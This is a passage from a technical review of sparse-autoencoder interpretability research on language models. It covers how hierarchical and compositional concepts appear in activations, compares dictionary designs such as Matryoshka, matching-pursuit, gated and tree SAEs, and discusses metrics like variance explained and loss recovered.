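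One commenter objected that the elephant in this example is just a collection of attributes, so the real features are the attributes. The commenter argued that a network that can handle a tiny pink elephant without a trunk should have a separate direction for elephants, independent of how they look. Bushnaq agrees that his scheme cannot represent an elephant without any attributes. He replies that the network can add "tiny" to "elephant", though this causes some interference, about 1/√50, or 0.14. He still thinks there should be an elephant feature, because describing the circuit that looks up facts about elephants in terms of fifty attributes would make it almost impossible to recognise.

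The example resembles that of punctuation and commas in one respect, since every comma is a punctuation mark. But if different circuits read different sets of directions, finding a good dictionary for the activations does not establish which features the network uses. Bushnaq suggests starting with the circuits and then checking which directions they read and write, as researchers do when they break weight matrices into parts.

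### The geometry of animals and mammals

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for parent and child directions without using an SAE. They studied the last step of a language model, which compares a vector λ(x) for the text so far with a vector γ(y) for each word y in the vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is

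P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′))

where the sum runs over every word y′. They estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, such as "animal" and "mammal", in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3.

Their theory predicts a right angle. If p is the vector for a parent concept and c is the vector for one of its children, then

p · (c − p) = 0

This means that p · c equals p · p for every child, so mammals, birds and fish all have the same component along the "animal" vector. Each child is then the sum of its parent and a perpendicular remainder, as in the earlier example of a comma as punctuation plus something specific to commas. Adding p to the vector for the text raises the scores for all these groups equally on average, so animals become more likely while the relative likelihood of mammals and birds stays about the same. The researchers also represent a category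 such as {mammal, bird, fish} as a polytope, a shape with one corner for each member. They report that the estimated vectors match these predictions.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object that the same right angles and polytopes appear almost everywhere in high-dimensional spaces, including where no hierarchy exists. They obtained similar results from random data.

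A small calculation shows how this can happen. Give the words "dog", "cat", "sparrow" and "robin" four perpendicular vectors of length one, so that they have no direction in common. Averaging all four gives an "animal" vector, and averaging the first two gives a "mammal" vector:

animal = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

mammal = (½, ½, 0, 0)

mammal − animal = (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼)

The product of the first and last vectors is 1/16 + 1/16 − 1/16 − 1/16 = 0, as the theory of Park and colleagues predicts. But this result doesn't depend on what the words mean. "Dog", "Tuesday", "seven" and "of" would also give zero, with "dog" and "Tuesday" as the child group. The product is zero for groups of any size, since p · c and p · p both equal one over the number of words in the parent group. Random vectors in a few thousand dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the result holds approximately for them too.

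Park and colleagues estimate their vectors with a more elaborate method than plain averaging, so this calculation only illustrates the objection. It does show that a purely local code can pass the test. The result for polytopes is even easier to get by chance, because any three points not on a line form a triangle.

The "animal" direction could still be real despite the objection. Predicting a left-out word from its siblings, as in the earlier punctuation example, could show whether the words share a direction. A right angle between the parent and the remainder can appear whether or not the words share one, so it is weak evidence that the network combines the two.

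A shared direction here would still only describe how the model scores possible next words. The vectors γ(y) are weights that stay the same for every input, so they do not show what the network computes when it reads about a sparrow. The method also needs each concept's words to be single tokens, which excludes most names of people and many names of places.

### Moving Paris to Germany

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied activations inside four language models, two Llama and two Qwen3, and tested whether changing those activations affects the models' answers. They used five hierarchies, covering locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. In the location hierarchy, for example, Japan is part of Eastern Asia, which is part of Asia. They kept only relations that the models could already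 identify in a multiple-choice test.

The model receives a prompt such as "Osaka is part of". For each level of a hierarchy, the researchers approximate the computation between two layers with a linear map, which takes the activation vector for "Osaka" at one layer to the vector for "Japan" at a later one. They then apply an approximate inverse of the map to the vector for "Japan", which gives a direction for "part of Japan" in the space where the network represents Osaka. They fit the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test them on Asia and Africa, so memorising a list of cities would not be enough to do well on the test.

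They measured decodability by choosing the parent whose direction best matched the child's activation vector and counting how often that choice was correct. They measured causal effect by changing the activations at every layer. For "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France and added the direction for Germany. They counted the change as a success if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

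The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column uses plain averages of the vectors for each parent's children instead of the researchers' directions.

| Hierarchy | Correct parent decoded | Answer changed | Answer changed, using averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 67% | 42% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% | 5% |
| People | 89% | 65% | 10% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% | 7% |
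| Organisms | 72% | 57% | 18% |

The changed answers are causal evidence that the network uses these broad directions, at least when someone asks it for the parent. The decoding results alone would not have shown this. A standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) identified the right parent for 72% of organisations, but its directions changed the answer for only 35%, even though its training data included some of the test data.

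The averages did worse on both measures. They correctly identified between 29% and 47% of parents and rarely changed an answer outside the location hierarchy. Averaging over children can estimate a parent direction in an additive code, but the average includes everything the children have in common, including properties that the network may not use to answer the question. A poor result for averages therefore does not prove that the network lacks a parent feature.

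The causal evidence also varies widely between models and subjects. On examples that all four models could answer, interventions for research topics succeeded only 12% to 19% of the time. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four, the correct parent could be decoded 80% of the time, but interventions succeeded only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model may not represent the information behind its answers linearly. They also chose settings for each model that gave high scores on both measures, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

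Decoding and changing the answer worked best when the inverse map used about 150 to 250 of the 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions in these models, much more than a single direction for each level. Maps fitted on one hierarchy, such as locations, could often decode parents in another, but using them to change the answer was much less successful and almost never worked for some pairs of hierarchies. The network therefore does not seem to have one general mechanism for "parent of" that it applies to both cities and athletes.

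Sakata and colleagues find a similar arrangement in each hierarchy. Directions within the same branch, such as Africa, tend to cluster, and within a branch they vary with depth. The hierarchies' sets of vectors differed from one another by 1.88 on average on a measure of overall shape, and from those of ordinary collections of nouns by 4.87. Some of this gap may come from processing, because the hierarchy vectors had gone through the inverse maps and averaging, while the noun vectors came directly from the network.

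The method's errors suggest that the directions for one level can be right when those for another are wrong. It placed Leping, a city in China, in India, but correctly placed it in Eastern Asia. It identified the dolphin as a cetacean, the group that contains whales and dolphins, but identified cetaceans as fish. These are errors in decoding, however, and the model itself could already answer questions about the relations in the test.

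Sakata and colleagues measured only which parent the model preferred, so the experiment does not show whether the rest of a child's representation stays intact when its parent changes. If the vector for Paris is the sum of a French part and a part specific to Paris, replacing France with Germany should make the model place Paris in Germany but still associate it with the Eiffel Tower and the Seine. If the model then treats Paris as Berlin, the replacement has moved the representation from one specific feature to another. The prompts also asked directly for the parent, so the results do not show how often the network uses the broad direction in ordinary text.

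### Combinations that nobody showed the dictionary

Independent features, such as colour and shape, allow a different test of whether the parts predict a combination that was left out. Uselis and colleagues found partly additive structure in image models, which shows that the parts can be decoded to some degree, but it doesn't establish that the network would respond to a sum of the parts as it responds to the real combination.

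*Supervised sparse auto-encoders as unconstrained feature models for semantic composition* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generates images from text. The researchers trained a decoder-only SAE to reconstruct the network's vectors from concepts named in advance. Training adjusted both the concepts' representations and the decoder's weights. The SAE could then reconstruct images with concept combinations absent from its training data. The researchers could also edit an image by changing a concept in the SAE's representation, without changing the text prompt.

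The edits are causal evidence, since changing the vector changed the image. They also come close to the unicorn test for Stable Diffusion, but it may have seen many of the combinations in training, even though they were new to the SAE. The experiment therefore tests whether a combination's representation can be predicted from its parts, but not whether the network can draw something it has never seen.

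Naming the concepts in advance avoids the merging that an L1 penalty encourages, but it also means that the researchers chose which parts to look for. A successful reconstruction shows that the network can work with those parts, but the network might work equally well with others, such as Bushnaq's animals and attributes. The test also concerns combinations of concepts in images, so it is only indirect evidence that a network adds "punctuation" to "comma".

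A researcher could apply the same approach to the latents for "the", replacing the real vector for "the" in physics with the held-out prediction from other words and subjects, then checking whether the model still predicts a word like "Lagrangian". If it does, the later layers can work with the sum, and the pair needs no feature of its own at that layer. If it doesn't, the network may have a separate feature for the pair or may combine "the" and physics by some rule other than addition. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* warns that such rules could systematically hide features, or combinations of features, from methods that look for meaningful vectors.

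## Dictionaries trained to hold broad and specific features together

Even if a network adds a punctuation vector to a comma vector, absorption can stop an ordinary SAE's punctuation latent from firing on commas. Researchers have therefore designed SAEs to keep a parent latent active alongside its children. Some use a different loss, while others change how the encoder picks latents or restrict which latents can fire together.

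### What an encoder can find

An SAE can only show structure that its encoder can express. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the encoder as two steps. For each latent, the encoder first computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. It then replaces the resulting list of numbers with the nearest list that its design allows. A ReLU encoder allows any list without negative numbers. A TopK encoder also limits the list to k positive numbers, so it keeps the k largest.

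Suppose a comma in a physics paper has readings of 0.9 for punctuation, 0.7 for comma, 0.6 for physics text and −0.2 for poetry. A ReLU encoder keeps the first three, but a TopK encoder with k = 2 drops physics text, although the feature is present. On a word with only one of these properties, the same TopK encoder also keeps a second latent if any other reading is positive.

Each rule limits the sets of inputs on which a latent can fire. A ReLU latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else. A TopK latent fires only if its value is among the k largest, which allows more complicated sets. But Hindupur and colleagues argue that using the same k for every input amounts to assuming that every concept needs the same number of dimensions. The circle for days of the week needs two, while many other features need one. In tests on artificial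 data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that did not fit the assumptions built into their design. The researchers conclude that no single design will suit every kind of concept.

A ReLU encoder can represent either a punctuation latent that fires on every punctuation mark or one that, because of absorption, doesn't fire on commas. The sparsity penalty determines which one is learned, and it favours the second.

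A dictionary design that keeps the punctuation latent active on commas has to assume something about hierarchy. If a comma latent can fire only when the punctuation latent does, then every input that activates the comma latent also activates the punctuation latent, whatever the network does. This containment is therefore not evidence of a hierarchy in the network.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and requires the first part of the dictionary to work without the rest. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose several prefix lengths m, such as the first 2,048 latents and the first 6,144, and add up the errors of all the reconstructions:

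L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + αL_aux

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and L_aux, weighted by α, is an extra term that brings back latents that have stopped firing. The encoder runs once, so a latent has the same activation in every reconstruction that includes it.

The toy model of absorption illustrates the effect of this training. The parent feature is active on 25% of inputs and the child feature on 5%. The dictionary has two latents, and the shorter prefix contains only the first.

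| Arrangement | Error, first latent alone | Error, both latents | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's latent first, no absorption | 0.25 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Parent's latent first, no absorption | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Parent's latent first, with absorption | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |

Putting the broad parent feature first reduces the total error by 0.20, so it moves to the front. Absorption, which adds no error in an ordinary SAE, then adds 0.05 because the first latent is inactive on inputs where it could have reconstructed the parent.

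Under an L1 penalty, a little absorption still lowers the loss. If the child's latent absorbs a fraction δ of the parent's direction, the error of the first latent rises in proportion to δ², while the penalty falls roughly in proportion to δ. With λ = 0.1 and the penalty applied to both reconstructions, the total loss is lowest when δ is about 0.1.

The same pressure discourages latents that merge independent features. With ten colours and ten shapes, a prefix of twenty latents can reconstruct all hundred combinations if each latent represents one colour or one shape. Twenty merged latents would match only twenty combinations. A later latent for "blue square" would reduce total activity only if the "blue" and "square" latents switched off, which would make the prefix's reconstruction worse.

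However, the loss discourages absorption only if some prefix includes the parent but not its children. If a parent and child are in the same prefixes, every reconstruction contains both or neither, and absorption again doesn't increase the loss. A first prefix of 2,048 latents, for example, has room for a punctuation latent and a latent for every common mark. The order of the latents also depends on how much error each one removes, which reflects a feature's strength as well as its breadth. A feature with strength 5 on 1% of inputs removes as much squared error as one with strength 1 on 25%.

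Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial data with a tree of 20 features. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents switched off when their children fired, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features almost exactly. Its training made this easier by adjusting the penalty to reach the true average number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model.

The next experiment compared Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch of inputs. The Matryoshka SAEs had 65,536 latents and five prefixes and were trained on Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. On 35 classification tasks, on subjects such as professions,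 sentiment and programming languages, probes using Matryoshka latents did better than probes using BatchTopK latents at every L0. The Matryoshka SAEs were also much better at removing one concept without disturbing others.

The drawbacks were small by comparison. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE. At higher L0, the two preserved the language model's predictions about equally well. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train.

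Variations on the design support the explanation of how it works. Using three prefixes instead of five improved predictions but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but clearly worsened predictions and interpretability scores. Giving the short prefixes less weight in the loss also increased absorption.

On models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers can list the relevant features of the board, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs and somewhat worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest this is partly because the chess model is small, so a high L0 uses a large share of its 512 dimensions. Still, the clearest gains are on tasks such as identifying a word's first letter, where absorption was already known to be a problem.

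### Hedging in the short prefixes

A short prefix is a narrow dictionary, so its latents are prone to hedging. In the toy model, adding the loss for both latents reduces the hedging but does not remove it. On inputs with only the parent, the first latent's tilt towards the child causes an error in both reconstructions, and the second latent cannot correct it because it would need a negative activation. The total error is lowest at a tilt of about 7 degrees. At that angle, the first latent contains 0.12 times as much of the child as of the parent, which is half the ratio for a latent trained alone.

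More prefixes make this worse for the most specific features. If four prefixes include the parent but not the child, and only the final reconstruction includes the child, the ratio rises to 0.19. The Matryoshka design therefore removes some absorption but adds some hedging. Bussmann and colleagues did not measure hedging, so how much the design adds in Gemma-2-2B is unknown.

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) report a pattern that hedging would produce. They used artificial data with eleven parent features, three of which had three children each. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart, but sibling latents pointed partly away from each other. If a parent's latent contains a little of every child, on an input with child A it also adds some of B and C. The latent for A has to cancel these, so its direction contains negative amounts of B and C.

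*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training still does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels. A "punctuation" latent that appears in only one run would be weak evidence of a feature in the network.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also call their design a Matryoshka SAE, but they nest levels of sparsity instead of parts of the dictionary. The SAE must reconstruct an input from its few most active latents and again from larger numbers of them, and any latent can be among the few. In the toy model, this kind of nesting encourages absorption instead of preventing it. On an input with both parent and child features, reconstructing from only the most active latent leaves an error of 1 if the features have separate latents, but no error if an absorbed latent represents the pair.

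### Choosing latents one at a time

The matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) of Costa and colleagues selects one latent, subtracts its contribution from the activation vector, and computes the next readings from what is left, called the residual. An ordinary encoder computes all its readings from the same activation vector. The method is based on matching pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm. It relies on parent directions being perpendicular to child directions, but sibling directions may overlap.

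For example, suppose the dictionary has latents for punctuation (p), for what is specific to commas (c) and for what is specific to semicolons (s). All three directions have length one, p is perpendicular to the other two, and the cosine between c and s is 0.8. A comma's activation vector is 2p + c.

| Vector to explain | Punctuation reading | Comma reading | Semicolon reading | Latent chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
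| 2p + c | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | Punctuation, at 2 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | Comma, at 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

In the first step, the encoder selects punctuation because it has the largest reading, and subtracts 2p. In the second step, it selects comma and subtracts c, which also removes the semicolon reading. A ReLU encoder using the same three directions would activate the semicolon latent at 0.8 unless its constant term prevented it.

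This procedure does not require the encoder to choose the parent first. If the dictionary also has an absorbed latent with the direction (p + c)/√2, its reading on the same comma is 3/√2, or about 2.12, so the encoder chooses it before punctuation. This leaves a remainder of 0.5p − 0.5c. The encoder then chooses punctuation at 0.5, leaving an error of −0.5c after two steps, whereas the separate punctuation and comma latents would have left no error. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best latent at each step does not guarantee the best combination.

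The residual is always perpendicular to the latent chosen last, but not necessarily to earlier ones. In the example, the residual −0.5c is perpendicular to p but not to the absorbed latent's direction. In trained SAEs, however, the researchers found that the residual was often nearly perpendicular to all the latents chosen so far.

When siblings in the artificial tree overlapped slightly or moderately, the MP-SAE was the only one of four designs that recovered both this overlap and the separation of parents from children. When siblings overlapped strongly, it recovered both less well, and eventually it preserved the separation between levels but not the overlap between siblings. The test suits the method because the data have the perpendicular structure that the method assumes. Real networks may lack this structure, and Golechha and colleagues showed that right angles between parent and child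 directions can appear without a hierarchy.

In four vision models, the MP-SAE explained more variance than the other designs at the same L0. Its dictionary contained more overlapping directions overall, but the latents it used together on one image overlapped less.

Another experiment, on independent features, used CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in one space. Ordinary SAEs trained on its representations of both mostly learned latents that responded only to images or only to captions, which is like having separate latents for blue squares and red squares but none for squares. The MP-SAE learned many more latents that responded to both. Costa and colleagues suggest that the MP-SAE's first steps account for whether the input is an image or a caption, leaving the shared content for later steps.

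The results for language are less favourable. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) trained several designs on GPT-2 Small. The MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction but did worse than ordinary TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting, and their latents were harder to interpret. The absorbed latent in the example above suggests a reason. The artificial tree had only 20 features, whereas a dictionary of 24,000 latents for text has room for many specific latents that include their parent's direction. The encoder selects such a latent whenever it has the largest reading.

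### Small dictionaries behind a gate

Matryoshka SAEs and MP-SAEs do not record which latent is the parent of which. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build this relation into the SAE. Each latent of an ordinary TopK SAE has its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 sublatents, which the encoder uses only if the top-level latent is active. The reconstruction is

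x̂ = Σⱼ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ sⱼ(Vⱼx))

where the sum runs over the active top-level latents. The first part is the activation of latent j times its direction. For the second part, the matrix Vⱼ reduces the activation vector to four or eight dimensions, the small SAE sⱼ keeps only its strongest sublatent, and Uⱼ maps the result back to the original space.

The design is based on the parent-plus-remainder geometry that Park and colleagues reported, so the doubts about that geometry also apply to it. Only one sublatent can fire under each parent, so the design also assumes that a parent's children are mutually exclusive, as comma and semicolon are.

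The gate removes most of the reward for absorption between a parent latent and its sublatents. The comma sublatent cannot replace the punctuation latent, because it switches off whenever the punctuation latent does. The punctuation latent could still activate just enough to open the gate while the sublatent carries the whole vector p + c. To discourage this, the loss includes the reconstruction error of the top-level latents alone, with a weight of 0.1. A second top-level latent for commas could still absorb the punctuation direction, since the gate applies only to sublatents.

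Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion Gemma-2-2B activation vectors from multilingual Wikipedia text. With 64 sublatents under each top-level latent, it reconstructed the activations about as well as a wider TopK SAE that needed four times the computation. The gate saves computation by letting the encoder skip the small dictionaries of inactive latents. Part of the gain may come from using more latents, since each input can activate 32 top-level latents and one sublatent under each, or 64, compared with 32 for the TopK SAE.

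On the first-letter task, absorption was lower and rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. The researchers also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active latents on the last token. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 appeared in only one of the two sets, compared with 9.8 for the TopK SAE. Between French and Spanish, the average was 5.7, compared with 7.2. The latents were somewhat less tied to one language, but half or more of the active latents still differed between English and each of the other three languages.

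One of their examples combines broad and specific features as a compositional account predicts. For a token in the name of the Belgian creator of the Smurfs, the SAE used a top-level latent for sounds like "pay", its sublatent for the spelling "Pey", and an independent latent for comic books. In a TopK SAE, none of the 32 active latents stood for comic books. The researchers chose this example and describe the result as typical, but they have no measure of how often it happens. They added a loss term to encourage compositional latents but say they are unsure whether it does, because it is unclear how to measure compositionality.

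### Which pairs are really parent and child

A gate ensures that a child latent fires only when its parent does, but not that the two are related in meaning. Cao and colleagues found a latent that fired on 20% of tokens with no recognisable meaning. It fired so often that it was active wherever many narrower latents were, so a search based on containment alone would identify it as their parent. Another latent fired on words for time, such as "today" and "morning". The containment criterion correctly matched it with a child for particular kinds of time expression, but also with one for "Republican" and "Democrat", even though the time latent fired only weakly on those words.

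They therefore add a second condition, which is that the parent must help to reconstruct the child's concept. If d* is the direction of the concept and d_p and d_c are the decoder directions of the parent and child latents, the score is

S = min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p)

For a comma with the vector p + c, d* is (p + c)/√2. Latents along p and c each have a dot product of 0.71 with d*, so the score is 0.71. If the supposed parent is perpendicular to both p and c, the score is zero.

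To estimate d*, the researchers train a linear probe to separate the inputs on which the child fires from all others. This method may understate a true parent's contribution to d*. A probe trained to distinguish commas from semicolons as well as from words will rely mostly on what is specific to commas, because both marks share the punctuation direction.

Their Tree SAE is built to meet both conditions. It arranges its latents in two or four layers, and each latent has either one parent in an earlier layer or none. A latent with a parent can fire only if the parent fires. Like the Matryoshka loss, the loss requires each layer, together with the layers before it, to reconstruct the input without the later layers. The punctuation latent therefore has to help reconstruct commas before the comma latent adds anything.

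Nobody knows the right tree in advance, so training also has to find it. The method periodically moves latents that have stopped firing to parents whose inputs account for much of the remaining error. In one run with four layers, this cut the share of dead latents to nearly zero, compared with 8% in one layer without it. Even so, Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs have more dead latents than other designs, since a latent under the wrong parent may never have a chance to fire.

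On GPT-2 Small, the Tree SAE matched the Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting and reconstructed the activations better than the Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. It also had many more pairs in which parent and child were both among the five latents closest to the probe's direction. Tree SAEs scored higher on this test even when the researchers ignored the built-in tree and searched for pairs by firing patterns, so the gate alone does not explain the result. But Tree SAEs are trained to meet the condition that the test measures, so a high score was likely.

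### Features with several parents

Both gated designs give each child only one parent. This works for commas, but a latent for "the" in mathematical text is a child of both "the" and mathematical text, and a tree can represent only one of these relations.

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, let each latent have any number of parents. Their adaptive graph SAE (AG-SAE) starts with a trained dictionary and considers whole sets of possible parents for each latent. All the parents in a set must usually be active when the child is, their combined contribution must resemble the child's, and the child must still reduce the reconstruction error when its parents are already active. The last requirement is meant to exclude children that only repeat their parents.

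The method then uses these links to undo absorption. It splits each child's direction into parts along its parents' directions and a remainder, and moves the parts along the parents' directions back to the parents. Suppose the comma latent has absorbed punctuation, so that its direction is (p + c)/√2 and its activation is 1.41, while the punctuation latent is at 0. The coefficient of p in that direction is 0.71, so the method raises the punctuation latent's activation to 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. The comma latent keeps c with an activation of 1, and the reconstruction remains p + c.

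The method can do this only if it has already found the link. Under the first requirement, a punctuation latent that never fires with commas does not qualify as their parent, so the method should miss the most complete cases of absorption. In a test with one round of this correction, measured absorption fell from 42% to 28%. Repeated rounds, each with further SAE training and a new search for links, could recover more.

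In the final dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, 65% of the latents had neither parents nor children. About 18% had one parent, 5% had several and 12% had children but no parent. These shares depend on the thresholds for accepting a link, but they suggest that many latents do not belong to a clear hierarchy, even when the method searches for one and trains the dictionary to strengthen it.

One latent fired on references to appellants in court cases. Its three parent latents fired on appeals, on forms of the word "appeal" and on parties to a lawsuit. When all three parents were active, the child was active 98.7% of the time, compared with at most 38% for any parent alone. Where all four were active, adding the child reduced the reconstruction error by only about 6% of the error with no latents. The child may represent something specific about appellants, but these figures would also fit a merged latent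 that mostly stands for the combination of its parents.

### Comparisons by rival teams

The same paper tests several earlier designs, including a forest-structured SAE by Luo and colleagues, which gives each child feature a single parent and uses dictionaries at several levels. On artificial data with 24 features, the forest SAE recovered 23 features but only two of the eight links to a single parent. An ordinary SAE recovered all 24 features and reconstructed the data perfectly but contained no information about links, so good features and reconstruction are not enough to identify the hierarchy.

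For Gemma-2-2B, Shen and colleagues measured the share of proposed links that passed three tests. The link had to hold on new data, the child had to add something to its parents, and a language model that read descriptions of the latents had to judge the relation meaningful.

| Dictionary | Absorption | Variance explained | Links passing all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, links found afterwards | 51.4% | 66.8% | 40.6% |
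| Matryoshka SAE, one parent per child | 12.7% | 68.0% | 22.4% |
| Forest SAE of Luo and colleagues | 10.2% | 66.5% | 51.1% |
| Tree SAE | 5.1% | 66.3% | 18.8% |
| AG-SAE | 9.2% | 67.0% | 69.6% |

All the SAEs had an L0 of about 50 except the Tree SAE, which had an L0 of 41. The Tree SAE had the least absorption but the fewest valid links, so reducing absorption does not by itself produce a correct hierarchy. It did slightly worse than the Matryoshka SAE on links, whereas Cao and colleagues found the reverse. The two teams used different models and different tests, and each team's design did best on that team's test of hierarchy.

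The first two tests for links closely resemble what AG-SAE's training rewards, so the judgements of meaning are better evidence. Among links to a single parent, 77% of AG-SAE's passed the test of meaning, compared with 69% for the ordinary SAE and 57% for the forest SAE. Shen and colleagues searched the ordinary SAE for links with the same range of possible parent sets as AG-SAE, so its high score may mean that how researchers search for links matters as much as how they train the dictionary. They cite *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) for the point that unrelated latents can look like parent and child because they fire together or have similar decoder directions.

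The last table lists the designs. Each paper used its own models and measures, so the gains in different rows are not comparable.

| Design | How it imposes a hierarchy | Reported gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | The first part of the dictionary must reconstruct the input alone | Absorption of 0.05 instead of 0.49 | Variance explained falls from 72% to 70%; about 50% more training time; hedging in short prefixes |
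| MP-SAE | Each latent explains what earlier ones left | More variance explained at the same L0 in four vision models | The encoder needs a separate step for each latent; more absorption than TopK in GPT-2 Small |
| Gated sub-dictionaries | A sublatent can fire only under its top-level latent | Matches a wider SAE with a quarter of the computation | Up to twice as many active latents; one parent per child |
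| Forest SAE | Each child has one parent in a set of trees | Absorption of 10% instead of 51% in a rival team's test | Almost none in variance explained; misses links to several parents |
| Tree SAE | A child needs an active parent, and each layer must reconstruct with those before it | More pairs that meet both conditions, and better reconstruction than TopK | More dead latents; one parent per child |
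| AG-SAE | Training strengthens links to any number of parents | 70% of links pass all three tests | Repeated rounds of searching and retraining |

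## How much of the data the features cover

Coverage can mean the share of the variance in a network's activations that a dictionary reconstructs, the share of the network's performance that remains when reconstructions replace the real activations, or the share of a list of concepts that have a latent. A dictionary can score high on one of these measures and low on another. The SAEs that Bussmann, Shen and their colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B explain between 66% and 72% of the variance in its activations, but this does not imply that these dictionaries contain two thirds of the network's features, or that the network would keep two thirds of its performance when using the reconstructions.

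### Variance, behaviour and concepts

The first measure compares the error of the reconstruction with the error of always guessing the average activation vector x̄:

variance explained = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here E is the average over inputs. The second measure, loss recovered, uses the language model's own loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next:

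loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_original is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and L_ablated is its loss when zeros replace them. If these are 3.0, 3.14 and 10.0, the SAE recovers 6.86 of a possible 7, or 98%. If zeros had raised the loss only to 4.0, the same reconstruction would have recovered 86%, so the percentage depends on how much replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss.

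The third measure is the number of entries in a list, such as the boroughs of London, that have a corresponding latent. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call a dictionary complete if every concept that a person wants to explain has a latent. They measure completeness only indirectly, through reconstruction.

Researchers can check a dictionary against the full list of features when the data is artificial. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. In the more realistic of their two settings, where some features were far more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features, but the other three, including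 a Matryoshka SAE, recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

Differences in how often the features occur explain much of this gap. Their frequencies ranged from one input in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 9% of features accounted for about 59% of all occurrences. Rarity doesn't explain all of the gap, though. When every feature was equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all 3,200.

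Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations while keeping every decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs still explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs, and scored 0.87 instead of 0.90 for interpretability. Training could change up to 36% of each direction's squared length, but the rest came from the random start.

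Variance explained can also be high because one direction dominates the activations. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions and at a few token positions. In the middle layer of the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, as Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance and the SAE rebuilds that direction almost perfectly, then

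unexplained share elsewhere ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor 1/(1 − w) is about 890. The effect was much smaller in Gemma Scope 2, a collection of published SAEs, where the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the overall share.

Loss recovered can similarly stay high when concepts are missing. If a concept occurs once in a million tokens and the reconstruction raises the loss by 5 whenever it occurs, the average loss rises by 0.000005. A thousand such concepts raise it by 0.005. With the losses of 3.0 and 10.0 in the example above, that increase lowers loss recovered by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

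### What width buys

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues measured loss recovered, the share of the MLP layer's reduction in loss that a dictionary preserves, in their one-layer model. A dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79%, and one of 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They strongly advise caution about these figures, because each further step towards 100% probably requires more features than the last. They add that some of the latents that contribute to the 79% may not be interpretable.

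A stricter test would replace each latent's activation with the one a language model predicts from the latent's written description, so that it measures only what people understand about the latents. Bricken and colleagues estimated that doing this naively for 100,000 latents would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one 4,096-token text at the prices of the time.

Leask and colleagues report both reconstruction error and loss recovered for their eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small. The SAE width doubles with each row of the table.

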